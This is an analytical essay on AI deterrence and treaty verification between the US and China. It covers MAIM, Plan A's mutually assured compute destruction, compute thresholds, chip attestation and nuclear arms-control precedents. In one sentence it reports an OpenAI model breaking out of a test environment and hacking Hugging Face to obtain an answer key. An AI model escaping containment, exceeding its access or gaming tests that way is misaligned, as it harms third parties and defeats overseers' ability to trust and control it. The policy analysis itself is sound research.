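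Hendrycks and Khoja say this is the wrong test, because MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation." A state acts before any attack, disrupting a project it considers an imminent threat. They concede that this is preemption, and describe the parallel with MAD as a teaching device. They say MAIM doesn't depend on attribution either, since a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it couldn't identify the saboteur.

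The reply about retaliation succeeds, because a state that wants to stop a training run doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. But it also makes the nuclear record less relevant, since the decades without nuclear war are evidence about retaliatory threats and provide little evidence about preemptive ones.

The reply about attribution is only partly right, because anonymous sabotage can stop a project but makes a poor warning. Hendrycks and Khoja want the early steps of the ladder to tell a rival that it has crossed a line. A government whose training run fails for no apparent reason may blame its own engineers or the wrong country. A saboteur that wants to warn a rival therefore has to give up some of its anonymity, which allows the rival to respond.

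That response is the biggest problem that Wildeford and Delaney raise, and Hendrycks and Khoja do not really solve it. A state that threatens sabotage can itself be deterred. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would therefore have to decide whether stopping an American AI project was worth a risk of nuclear war, and Wildeford and Delaney think it might prefer to risk American domination. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American policy as evidence that vague threats deter cyberattacks. If the policy does deter cyberattacks, it may also protect American data centres from the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

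Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that norms will change. Governments now regard AI training as normal business and missile strikes on data centres as outrageous. But MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930, they note, and they expect officials to accept sabotage as self-defence once it is clear what superintelligence could do. Officials may come to accept this, but the victim decides whether to retaliate, and a government whose data centre has just been destroyed may be especially reluctant to see the attack as defensive.

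Wildeford and Delaney also describe how the United States could reject MAIM by fortifying its AI projects, concealing their progress and threatening massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed redlines. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a secret, fortified race to cause panic. Both pairs could be right, in which case a government that can't reach an agreement would have no safe option.

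### Seeing the danger in time

A state can sabotage a dangerous project only if it knows about the project. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states would know. Spies and satellites are good at finding chips, data centres and large computing workloads, but these may be poor indicators of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which it had built for considerably less than American frontier models cost, partly through better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them.

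Arnold describes two ways a government could misjudge when to sabotage a rival. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, mistake this for a final push to superintelligence and order sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until China had won the race. Each government would know that the other could make these mistakes, and either might attack first if it thought the other was about to attack on a false alarm.

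More spying would not fully solve the problem. At least a dozen American companies develop frontier AI, some of them at many sites, so spies would have a lot to watch. Agents who learn how advanced a rival's project is may also learn how to copy it, and the rival can't easily tell which they came for. (The defender who commented under Wildeford and Delaney's article counts theft of model weights as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states.) A state might also understate its progress to avoid an attack, which would make the other side trust the evidence even less.

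Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but reply again that this is true of any race to superintelligence. Their reply is stronger here because their proposals include transparency and inspections, which address the problem directly. But the threat of sabotage also gives states reasons to hide their work, since a government will hesitate to admit inspectors if their reports can be used to choose targets. Hendrycks and Khoja believe the threat instead encourages inspections, because states will build an inspection system only when they have a strong reason to, such as the fear of being sabotaged by mistake. Neither side has much evidence about which effect would be stronger.

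The remaining objection concerns speed. In *Refining MAIM*, a critique written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis questions whether outsiders could detect any stage of AI progress early enough to stop what follows. If a recursion took only days or weeks, it would be useless as a redline. MIRI, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, does not reject force in principle. The paper recalls that MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposed an international moratorium in 2023 whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

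According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also say that inspections would let states agree on earlier redlines with more room for error. The argument for inspections is safer because it doesn't require the forecasts to be right. The argument from timing also becomes weaker as computing power grows, because a recursion that would take a year on one stock of chips could take weeks on a much larger one.

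### The comparison with Iran

Since MAIM is a form of preemption, its closest precedent may be the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, a comparison Hendrycks and Khoja make briefly. The history supports part of their case, that states will sabotage programmes they fear and escalate from covert methods to open attack. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged roughly 1,000 centrifuges at the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and killed several scientists, and the United States then bombed three sites, including Fordow, which Iran had built inside a mountain.

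But the threat did not deter Iran. Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet had damaged and later enriched uranium to higher levels than before. It also had Fordow, a fortified site of the kind MAIM's supporters hope states will avoid building. The attacks may have delayed Iran's program, which would count as a success by Hendrycks and Khoja's standard, since they say MAIM only has to work for some years until states agree on something more stable. The example gives less support to the hope that the threat alone would be enough.

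Iran was also an easier target than China or the United States would be. It had no nuclear weapons, and it responded to the American bombing by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving warning. A ceasefire followed within days. If the United States attacked Chinese data centres, China could respond by destroying American cities.

The threshold was also clearer for Iran's nuclear program than it is for an AI recursion, which has no equivalent of an enrichment percentage. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5%, weapons use about 90%, and inspectors could report that Iran had reached 60%.

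The loss of inspections after the June 2025 attacks on Iran is perhaps the most troubling part of the episode for MAIM. The attacks damaged the plants, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could no longer verify the whereabouts of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. The same problem would be worse with AI, because model weights can be copied before an attack and a copy takes up very little space.

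### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. In his account, MAD worked because a first strike was futile, whereas under MAIM both sides would constantly prepare one. A state that waited in a crisis might lose its chance to strike.

He also disputes the danger that MAIM is meant to prevent. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and unevenly, with AI far ahead in some fields and slow to make a difference in others. Even a brilliant discovery takes time to test and manufacture. If he is right, neither country will gain absolute power over the other in a single moment, so an attack will never be the only way to prevent it. The greater danger would be a series of separate emergencies, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, or an AI system causing harm on its own. Mazarr thought in early 2026 that the first of these might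 be only months away. A Chinese missile strike would not have helped with what happened in July, when an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key, as 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* recounts.

His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would cooperate on dangers that both fear, such as AI-designed biological weapons.
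- **Intelligence and awareness.** Each would learn as much as it could about the other's progress, and the United States would build systems to detect misuse and loss of control and to trace attacks.
- **Continued investment.** The United States would keep developing and using AI, so that it never fell far enough behind to consider something desperate.
- **Resilience.** It would disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, and prepare the rest of society, from power grids to disaster services, to withstand AI-related attacks and accidents.

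Resilience matters most to Mazarr because he wants it to deter attacks, as guaranteed retaliation did in the Cold War. An attacker would have little to gain if it knew that its victim would survive and could respond. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, offers a related proposal to deter conflict by making the whole AI ecosystem harder to disrupt.

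Mazarr wants data centres protected, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's MAIM proposal would keep them exposed. Both sides can appeal to the Cold War, when the superpowers protected their missiles but agreed to leave their cities exposed. Protecting a data centre calms the rivalry if the data centre is like a missile submarine, but if it could produce a system that disarms the other side, protecting it raises tensions, as building a missile shield would.

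The right comparison depends mainly on how suddenly AI could produce a decisive advantage. Mazarr admits that a single profound threshold would change his analysis, and that leaders may act on a belief in one even if it does not exist. His case for gradual change is weaker than it was at the start of 2026, because METR has since found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. Still, a doubling is far from an overnight leap. Much of his programme, such as better cybersecurity and plans for disasters, would be worth having whether change is gradual or sudden, but the promise not to attack depends on his forecast more than any other part.

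### Mutually assured compute destruction

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, offers a third arrangement. In its detailed scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and put off superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project recommends the plan but, according to 80,000 Hours, gives something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

Under Plan A, companies publish their frontier research and continue to build data centres, but governments forbid rapid recursive self-improvement. Computing power keeps growing during the agreement, so if the agreement collapsed, the race would resume with far more chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told 80,000 Hours that a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* rates a breakdown as a bigger and more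 neglected risk than secret projects. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a discouraging precedent, since it barely lasted two years, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* notes.

The proposed safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction. Each country could destroy the data centres that the other had built since the agreement, but older chips would be exempt. If the agreement broke down, both countries would return to roughly the computing power they had at the start.

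Kokotajlo describes two ways to arrange this and would use both. New American chips would need a regular code from China to keep running, and Chinese chips a code from the United States, so either country could shut down the other's chips by withholding the code. The countries would also build their new data centres abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, for example. If the agreement collapsed, China could seize the American sites and the United States the Chinese ones. The staff would presumably destroy their chips first to keep them from the enemy, but their country would still lose them. Someone might hack the codes, but an army could easily tell whether it had captured a building. Kokotajlo is open to host countries other than Canada and Mongolia, and expects that some would welcome the money and influence.

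This would restore several conditions of MAD that MAIM lacks. Both countries would know they were vulnerable because they had agreed to be, much as they did in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. With research in the open and inspectors monitoring the chips, each could see what the other was doing. Each could also carry out its threat reliably without firing missiles at the other's homeland, which answers much of the RAND objection about hundreds of targets. Attribution would be simple because few governments would hold the codes or have troops near the sites.

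The redline would remain vague. Kokotajlo wants governments to settle most disputes through ordinary diplomacy and destroy compute only when they fear something more than the resulting economic damage. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A describes the stalemate in detail but contains no decision procedures.

#### Who would press the button?

The most serious criticism is Tom Davidson's, which appears in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under MAD, fear of retaliation prevents a nuclear attack. By the same reasoning, China would refrain from destroying American data centres for fear that the United States would destroy Chinese ones. But the destruction is supposed to punish cheating, so fear of retaliation would protect a country that cheats.

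The threat to respond to a violation becomes less believable as the agreement gets older, because each country has more to lose by carrying it out. Suppose the United States breaks the agreement and starts a recursion. China would certainly lose its own data centres if it responded, and would face only some chance of disaster if it didn't. If the disaster would be a loss of 1,000 for China and it puts the chance at 10%, its expected loss is 100, so it should respond if losing its data centres would be a smaller loss than that. Early in the agreement, that loss might be 30. Ten years later, when much of the economy runs on AI, it might be 300, and China should then respond only if it thinks disaster is more than 30% likely.

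Davidson thinks the real losses would be even greater. A country that cheated could soon replace what it had lost if it kept its chip factories and robots, so China would have to destroy those too, and would lose its own. By then, such factories and robots could make up most of the physical economy. China would also have another reason to hesitate, because it would fall further behind the United States. Under Plan A's projections for 2040, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. If only the exempt older chips survived, the United States would have 80% and China 8%, so China's compute would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it.

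Kokotajlo agrees that the costs would be huge, and says this is deliberate. If destroying compute cost little, governments would threaten it over tariffs. He wants them to use it only to prevent something worse, and he expects that a country would do so if it believed it was about to lose everything. He also accepts that a president might call the others' bluff, perhaps after enough progress on safety that disaster seemed unlikely but possible. In that case, he says, the world would at least have had several more years to prepare. This is a reasonable defence of Plan A as a whole, but it implies that the threat is weakest against moderate risks, and a government facing economic collapse might consider a 10% chance of catastrophe moderate.

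The other difficulty is time. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make a recursion about five times faster. Davidson calculates from its projections that compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. A recursion that would have taken a year without the agreement would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. By then, a government that needed a few days to confirm a violation and debate its response would act too late.

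Davidson suggests that, as the stock of compute grows, governments could let highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. This would solve both problems, since the systems would act without delay and regardless of the economic damage. But it would also remove the kind of judgment that Stanislav Petrov exercised in 1983. A false alarm would then destroy much of two economies before anyone could question it, though it would not kill millions of people.

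Davidson would prefer to avoid the problem by banning new data centres and chip factories and allowing AI to improve slowly through better software. If that agreement collapsed, the racers would have no hidden reserve of chips, and building more would take them time. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but prefers his own version because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also thinks new kinds of AI are more likely to defeat existing safety methods than larger versions of familiar ones, and that some safe methods may need ten times as much compute. Davidson replies that his plan is easier to reverse than Kokotajlo's, because governments could build more data centres after a ban but would find it very hard to give up ones they had already built.

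## Checking compliance: from test bans and missiles to AI training

In early 1963, talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on banning all nuclear tests got stuck on verification, which means checking that the other side is keeping an agreement. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, which would also give them a chance to spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven.

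The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, as Daley notes, and the talks on a full ban failed. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect violations from outside the other's territory. It did not ban underground tests, and both countries went on to carry out more of them than all their tests before the treaty combined.

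Neither number of inspections came from a seismologist's calculation. Suppose 100 suspicious tremors occur in a year, ten of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three inspections would have a 27% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. Better seismographs would improve the odds by ruling out obvious earthquakes, but a government would still have to decide how much risk of missing a secret test it could accept.

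### How the superpowers counted missiles

The first missile treaties avoided the problem by relying on satellites. Under the agreements of 1972, each superpower counted the other's missiles from orbit and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its own weapons from them. This worked for missile silos, which are large and fixed, but less well for mobile missiles. Satellites also could not show how many warheads a missile carried.

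Under the INF Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In the treaty's first years, if the United States asked, Soviet crews also had six hours to open the garage roofs at a mobile missile base and bring the missiles out for satellites to photograph.

The treaty banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the two as identical from the outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors identified the type by measuring the pattern of neutrons coming from the missile. They could confirm that a missile was legal without learning how its warhead worked.

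New START, which took effect in 2011, combined several of these methods. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Twice a year, the two countries exchanged data on their missiles, launchers and bombers, and they told each other when these moved. Each could also make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors picked a missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts had covered to hide their shape. The hosts didn't know in advance which missile the inspectors would pick, so a few inspections could test the accuracy of the whole declaration.

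The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) noted that the two countries had no agreed limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades, and mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and by August they were discussing neither. In late September the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and agreed that nuclear risks needed reducing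 (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but this statement of intent set no limits.

Good verification lets a government see whether its rival is keeping an agreement, but both governments have to want the agreement. New START ended even though inspectors still knew how to count warheads.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Daley draws on a theory by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is so rare. A state won't sign an agreement unless it can see enough to judge whether its rival is complying. But the same access can reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a war.

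An agreement is therefore possible only if the inspected state can tolerate the least access that would satisfy the inspecting state. Suppose China needed at least four visits to American sites a year, and the United States could allow up to six without revealing too much. They could settle on five. If China needed at least eight, no number would suit both, even if both sincerely wanted the agreement.

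The fear that inspections will be used for spying is reasonable. In the 1990s, American intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why some technologies are easier to reach agreements on than others by asking how easily inspectors can tell permitted uses from prohibited ones and how deeply the technology is embedded in civilian life. If the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is embedded in ordinary industry, inspections expose more unrelated secrets.

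Missile silos do well on both counts, since they are easy to recognise and no ordinary business operates inside them. Biotechnology does badly on both, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of inspections, although Daley adds that disputes over biodefence and export controls also helped to cause the failure of the negotiations.

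Inspections always leave some doubt, and in her history of nuclear verification, Nancy Gallagher treats the acceptable amount as a political choice. Opponents of a full test ban correctly pointed out that a cheater could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. But the cheater would also have needed suitable rock, a way to dig the cavity in secret, and a way to hide other traces. Opponents stressed how much might go undetected, while supporters stressed the difficulty of cheating this way and the consequences for a country that was caught. Both sides had technical arguments, but they could not determine from the science alone how much verification was "adequate."

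### Where AI falls on these scales

From the outside, a large AI data centre is more like a missile silo than a fermenter. It stays in one place, uses a great deal of electricity and contains thousands of specialised chips. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) notes that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres.

Inside, a data centre is more like the fermenter. The same chips may train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next, and a cluster may also serve intelligence agencies or the military. Inspectors checking whether a training run exceeded a limit might want to know how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. Daley points out that a rival could learn from this how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a company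 organises its most valuable work.

Fujimoto and Benz object more broadly that nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements that trained experts could check against objective standards, while AI has no equivalent method for detecting a harmful outcome before it happens. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. This is a strong argument against a treaty on what models are disposed to do, but a weaker one against a limit on the size of training runs, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. They would still need to know whether the size of a run is a good guide to its danger.

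### What a compute agreement would involve

Daley analyzes an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare any training run above a set number of operations before starting it. Each country would get early warning of what the other was training, but the agreement would not cap either country's AI.

The two countries would start by listing their large clusters of AI chips. National laws would require AI companies and cloud providers to keep logs that nobody could alter without leaving traces. A joint secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with the chip lists and other monitoring data.

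Hardware attestation would make the logs harder to fake. In a typical design, the manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a short record of its work, such as the number of operations it has performed. Inspectors can check the signature without seeing the model or its training data. But they can trust the record only if the chip's owner, possibly with help from a government's engineers, can't extract the key or make the chip sign a false record.

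If the records were inconsistent, the secretariat could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspicious site at short notice. Random checks would work better here than in the earlier test-ban example. Suppose a country uses 1,000 of its 100,000 listed chips for an undeclared training run, and each chip keeps a reliable record. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. But they can't check chips missing from the list, and keeping the list complete is more like the task of nuclear safeguards.

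Inspectors would also have to act quickly. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but that running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, so once a dangerous model exists, its owner may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy. Daley therefore wants chips to report during training, with a challenge process fast enough to stop a run before it finishes.

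Barnett describes a stricter regime that would ban runs above the threshold. States would move all but their smallest clusters into monitored data centres and restrict research that made small runs more powerful. If they did not trust any monitoring device, they could switch off their chips as a last resort and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. A shutdown would be much easier to verify, but it would end the economic benefits of running existing AI.

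Military sites would be a problem for either version. A government that opened all its declared data centres might still have to convince its rival that it had no cluster on a secret base.

### How quickly a threshold ages

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The two governments argued for years about whether some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit, but a 150-kiloton explosion was as powerful in 1990 as it had been in 1974. A limit on the number of computing operations used to train an AI model is less stable because developers keep learning to do more with each operation.

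If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, it performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. A training run at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need about 29,000 chips for 100 days, which would require a large industrial site. But if training efficiency triples every year, a developer can produce an equally capable model two years later with a ninth of the operations, far below the threshold. That run would need only about 3,200 chips for 100 days. Alternatively, the original 29,000 chips could complete it in 11 days, leaving inspectors much less time to respond.

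Tripling may be too cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of roughly two to six times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the estimate in its title. The number of chips in the example depends heavily on which figure is right:

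| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after one year | Chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 14,500 | 7,200 |
| 3 times | 9,600 | 3,200 |
| 10 times | 2,900 | 290 |
| 60 times | 480 | 8 |

In the first two rows, lowering a treaty's threshold could probably keep it effective for several years. In the last row, the chips would fit in a single server after two years, and nobody could inspect every building that might contain one.

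The highest figures are open to doubt. Epoch AI warns that researchers have little data and that published estimates of the yearly gain range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. It also thinks that much of the gain comes from better training data. Developers generate some of that data with larger models and use it to train smaller ones. A treaty that stopped anyone from building larger models would gradually cut off this source of improvement.

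*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests another way a limit might slow its own decay. It finds that most of the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two innovations that both help more as computing power grows. In one of its comparisons, described by Epoch AI, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If future innovations follow the same pattern, they will help small hidden clusters less than large ones. But the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper extends the trend to runs 100,000 times larger.

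The most popular threshold, 10²⁶ operations, already appears out of date. In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. A tenfold cut offsets one year of progress in training efficiency at Epoch AI's best guess, or about two years if efficiency only triples each year. Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of its rivals, which makes the recommendation more credible.

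*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) treats the news as a serious blow to compute-based agreements, including Plan A, which would publish new algorithms on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities need. As an illustration, he supposed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods were three times as efficient, so matching it would still take 10²⁶. This is a fair point about the present frontier, but at Epoch AI's best guess, matching the same model a year later would take only 10²⁵.

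Data from OpenAI suggest that AI progress may have sped up in 2026. In November the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast.

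Adding a row for seven times to the table would be a mistake, because loss falls both when a developer uses more computing power and when it uses that power better, and the trend in loss does not separate the two. The jump may also be partly a one-off. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another forum user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though he doubts it. Progress on measures of what the finished models can do did not speed up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

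METR has found signs of acceleration at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so thresholds may well be going out of date faster than older estimates suggest. The parties to a treaty with a fixed threshold would need to revise it at least once a year, whereas New START's limits stayed the same for 15 years.

### Measuring the model instead

One response is to measure the model itself instead of relying on compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss data to promote a version of this idea. He wants AI companies to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

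A limit on loss would remain effective for longer than a limit on compute as training became more efficient, because a company with a more efficient method would reach the loss limit sooner. But it would not cover anything done after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published in reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) emphasises that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and follow instructions. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

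Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its measured loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss subtler ones without reading the company's training methods and data. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as part of a larger set of limits, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance.

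Companies in one country might accept such an auditor, but between the United States and China it poses a severe form of Coe and Vaynman's problem. Counting chips reveals roughly how much computing a country has, while auditing loss could reveal how to build the model. As a compute threshold becomes outdated, negotiators have two options, both of which require more access than the original agreement did. They can lower the threshold, which brings many more sites under inspection, or measure capabilities, which brings inspectors closer to the secrets.

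### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley argues that technology can worsen this problem, although people often hope it will let states verify more while intruding less. An AI system that is good at spotting a prohibited training run in a set of records will also be good at extracting other secrets from them. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, hiring records and electricity use, they might show when its next model is due. A rival could also store the records and analyse them later with better AI.

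In the earlier example, China needs four visits and the United States can tolerate six. Suppose better analysis means that China now needs only three visits, but also lets it learn as much from two visits as it used to learn from six. The United States will then allow only two, so better monitoring has made a previously possible agreement impossible.

Daley thinks the fear of spying can feed on itself. A state that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which makes the fear worse. In an AI treaty, opponents could ask how small a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly they must find it, and how to count a run that a company has split between several sites. These are reasonable questions, but someone who wanted to kill the treaty could raise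 the standard after each answer.

The argument is convincing for tools that extract more information from the same data, but much less so for tools that establish a single fact and reveal almost nothing else. The neutron detector was a technical improvement that made the INF Treaty easier to accept, because inspectors could use it to tell which missile they were looking at without learning the warhead's design.

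Daley's main remedy is to build AI monitoring with a property he calls filterability: the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on inspectors' promises to ignore everything else. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says it remains a conjecture that this would work against a determined state. No filter can stop a country's intelligence agencies from combining the results with what they already know.

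Daley also wants experts to test possible ways of cheating before political positions become fixed. They would agree in advance on which threats to consider, disclose their funding, and have other teams repeat the work. A panel that both governments trusted could handle sensitive tests and publish its conclusions without revealing how to cheat. This would make it harder to invent a new technical crisis whenever an agreement was close, though it would not settle how much doubt is acceptable. Daley expects these measures to slow the cycle rather than end it.

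### Testing the methods before a treaty

Mauricio Baker was more hopeful in his 2023 study *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He reviewed how verification had worked in three kinds of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems for AI would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators had managed. States would need secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. They would also need to build a partial verification system early, so they could complete it quickly if the political will appeared.

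Baker was considering AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips. That still describes the largest training runs, so his conclusion holds up better for an agreement that covers only the frontier than for one that also tries to stop everyone else from catching up. In the table's third row, the number of chips falls from 29,000 to 290 in two years, which shows how quickly a model can leave the group that needs thousands of chips.

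Later work has added methods that do not depend on the chips alone. In 2025 Baker and colleagues described six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. Many of the devices did not yet exist. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* relies more on human inspectors, who would work alongside employees in laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware by hand. It argues that this would make an unapproved run extremely difficult to hide. That may well be true of sites that inspectors can enter, but they would also gain far more collateral information than a filtered report would give them, so the United States and China would probably find this method the hardest to accept.

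Rivals can test verification together before they agree on a treaty. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each. This helped resolve the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit, and the treaty that set the limit took effect in 1990, 16 years after the two governments signed it.

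The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body of seismologists and other specialists, did similar work on a larger scale. It spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring stations are running and have detected every North Korean nuclear test.

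AI negotiators don't have two decades. Daley proposes short rounds of testing in which chip makers, cloud companies, AI laboratories and independent scientists find out what each method can detect, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. He suggests the first rounds could be unofficial. Unofficial testing has a precedent too. In 1986, two years before the Joint Verification Experiment, a private American environmental group made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences and set up seismographs near the main Soviet test site.

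## Controlling the materials: the Non-Proliferation Treaty applied to chips and models

No country can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons focused on these materials. In 1946 the United States proposed putting them under international ownership. The proposal failed, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 instead let states keep nuclear material if inspectors could account for it. People who want similar controls on AI usually treat chips, and sometimes model weights, as the equivalent of uranium.

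### The Baruch Plan

The American proposal began as a March 1946 report by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who wrote it. The report assumed that inspections alone would not be enough, so it proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would control all uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. States would keep their power stations and ordinary research. A government would commit a violation simply by running its own enrichment plant, so nobody would have to work out what the plant was for.

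The Authority would also do its own research. An agency that only enforced rules would not have known enough to recognise new threats, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory history of the report. The Authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed. Plan A's data centres in Mongolia and Canada serve a similar purpose.

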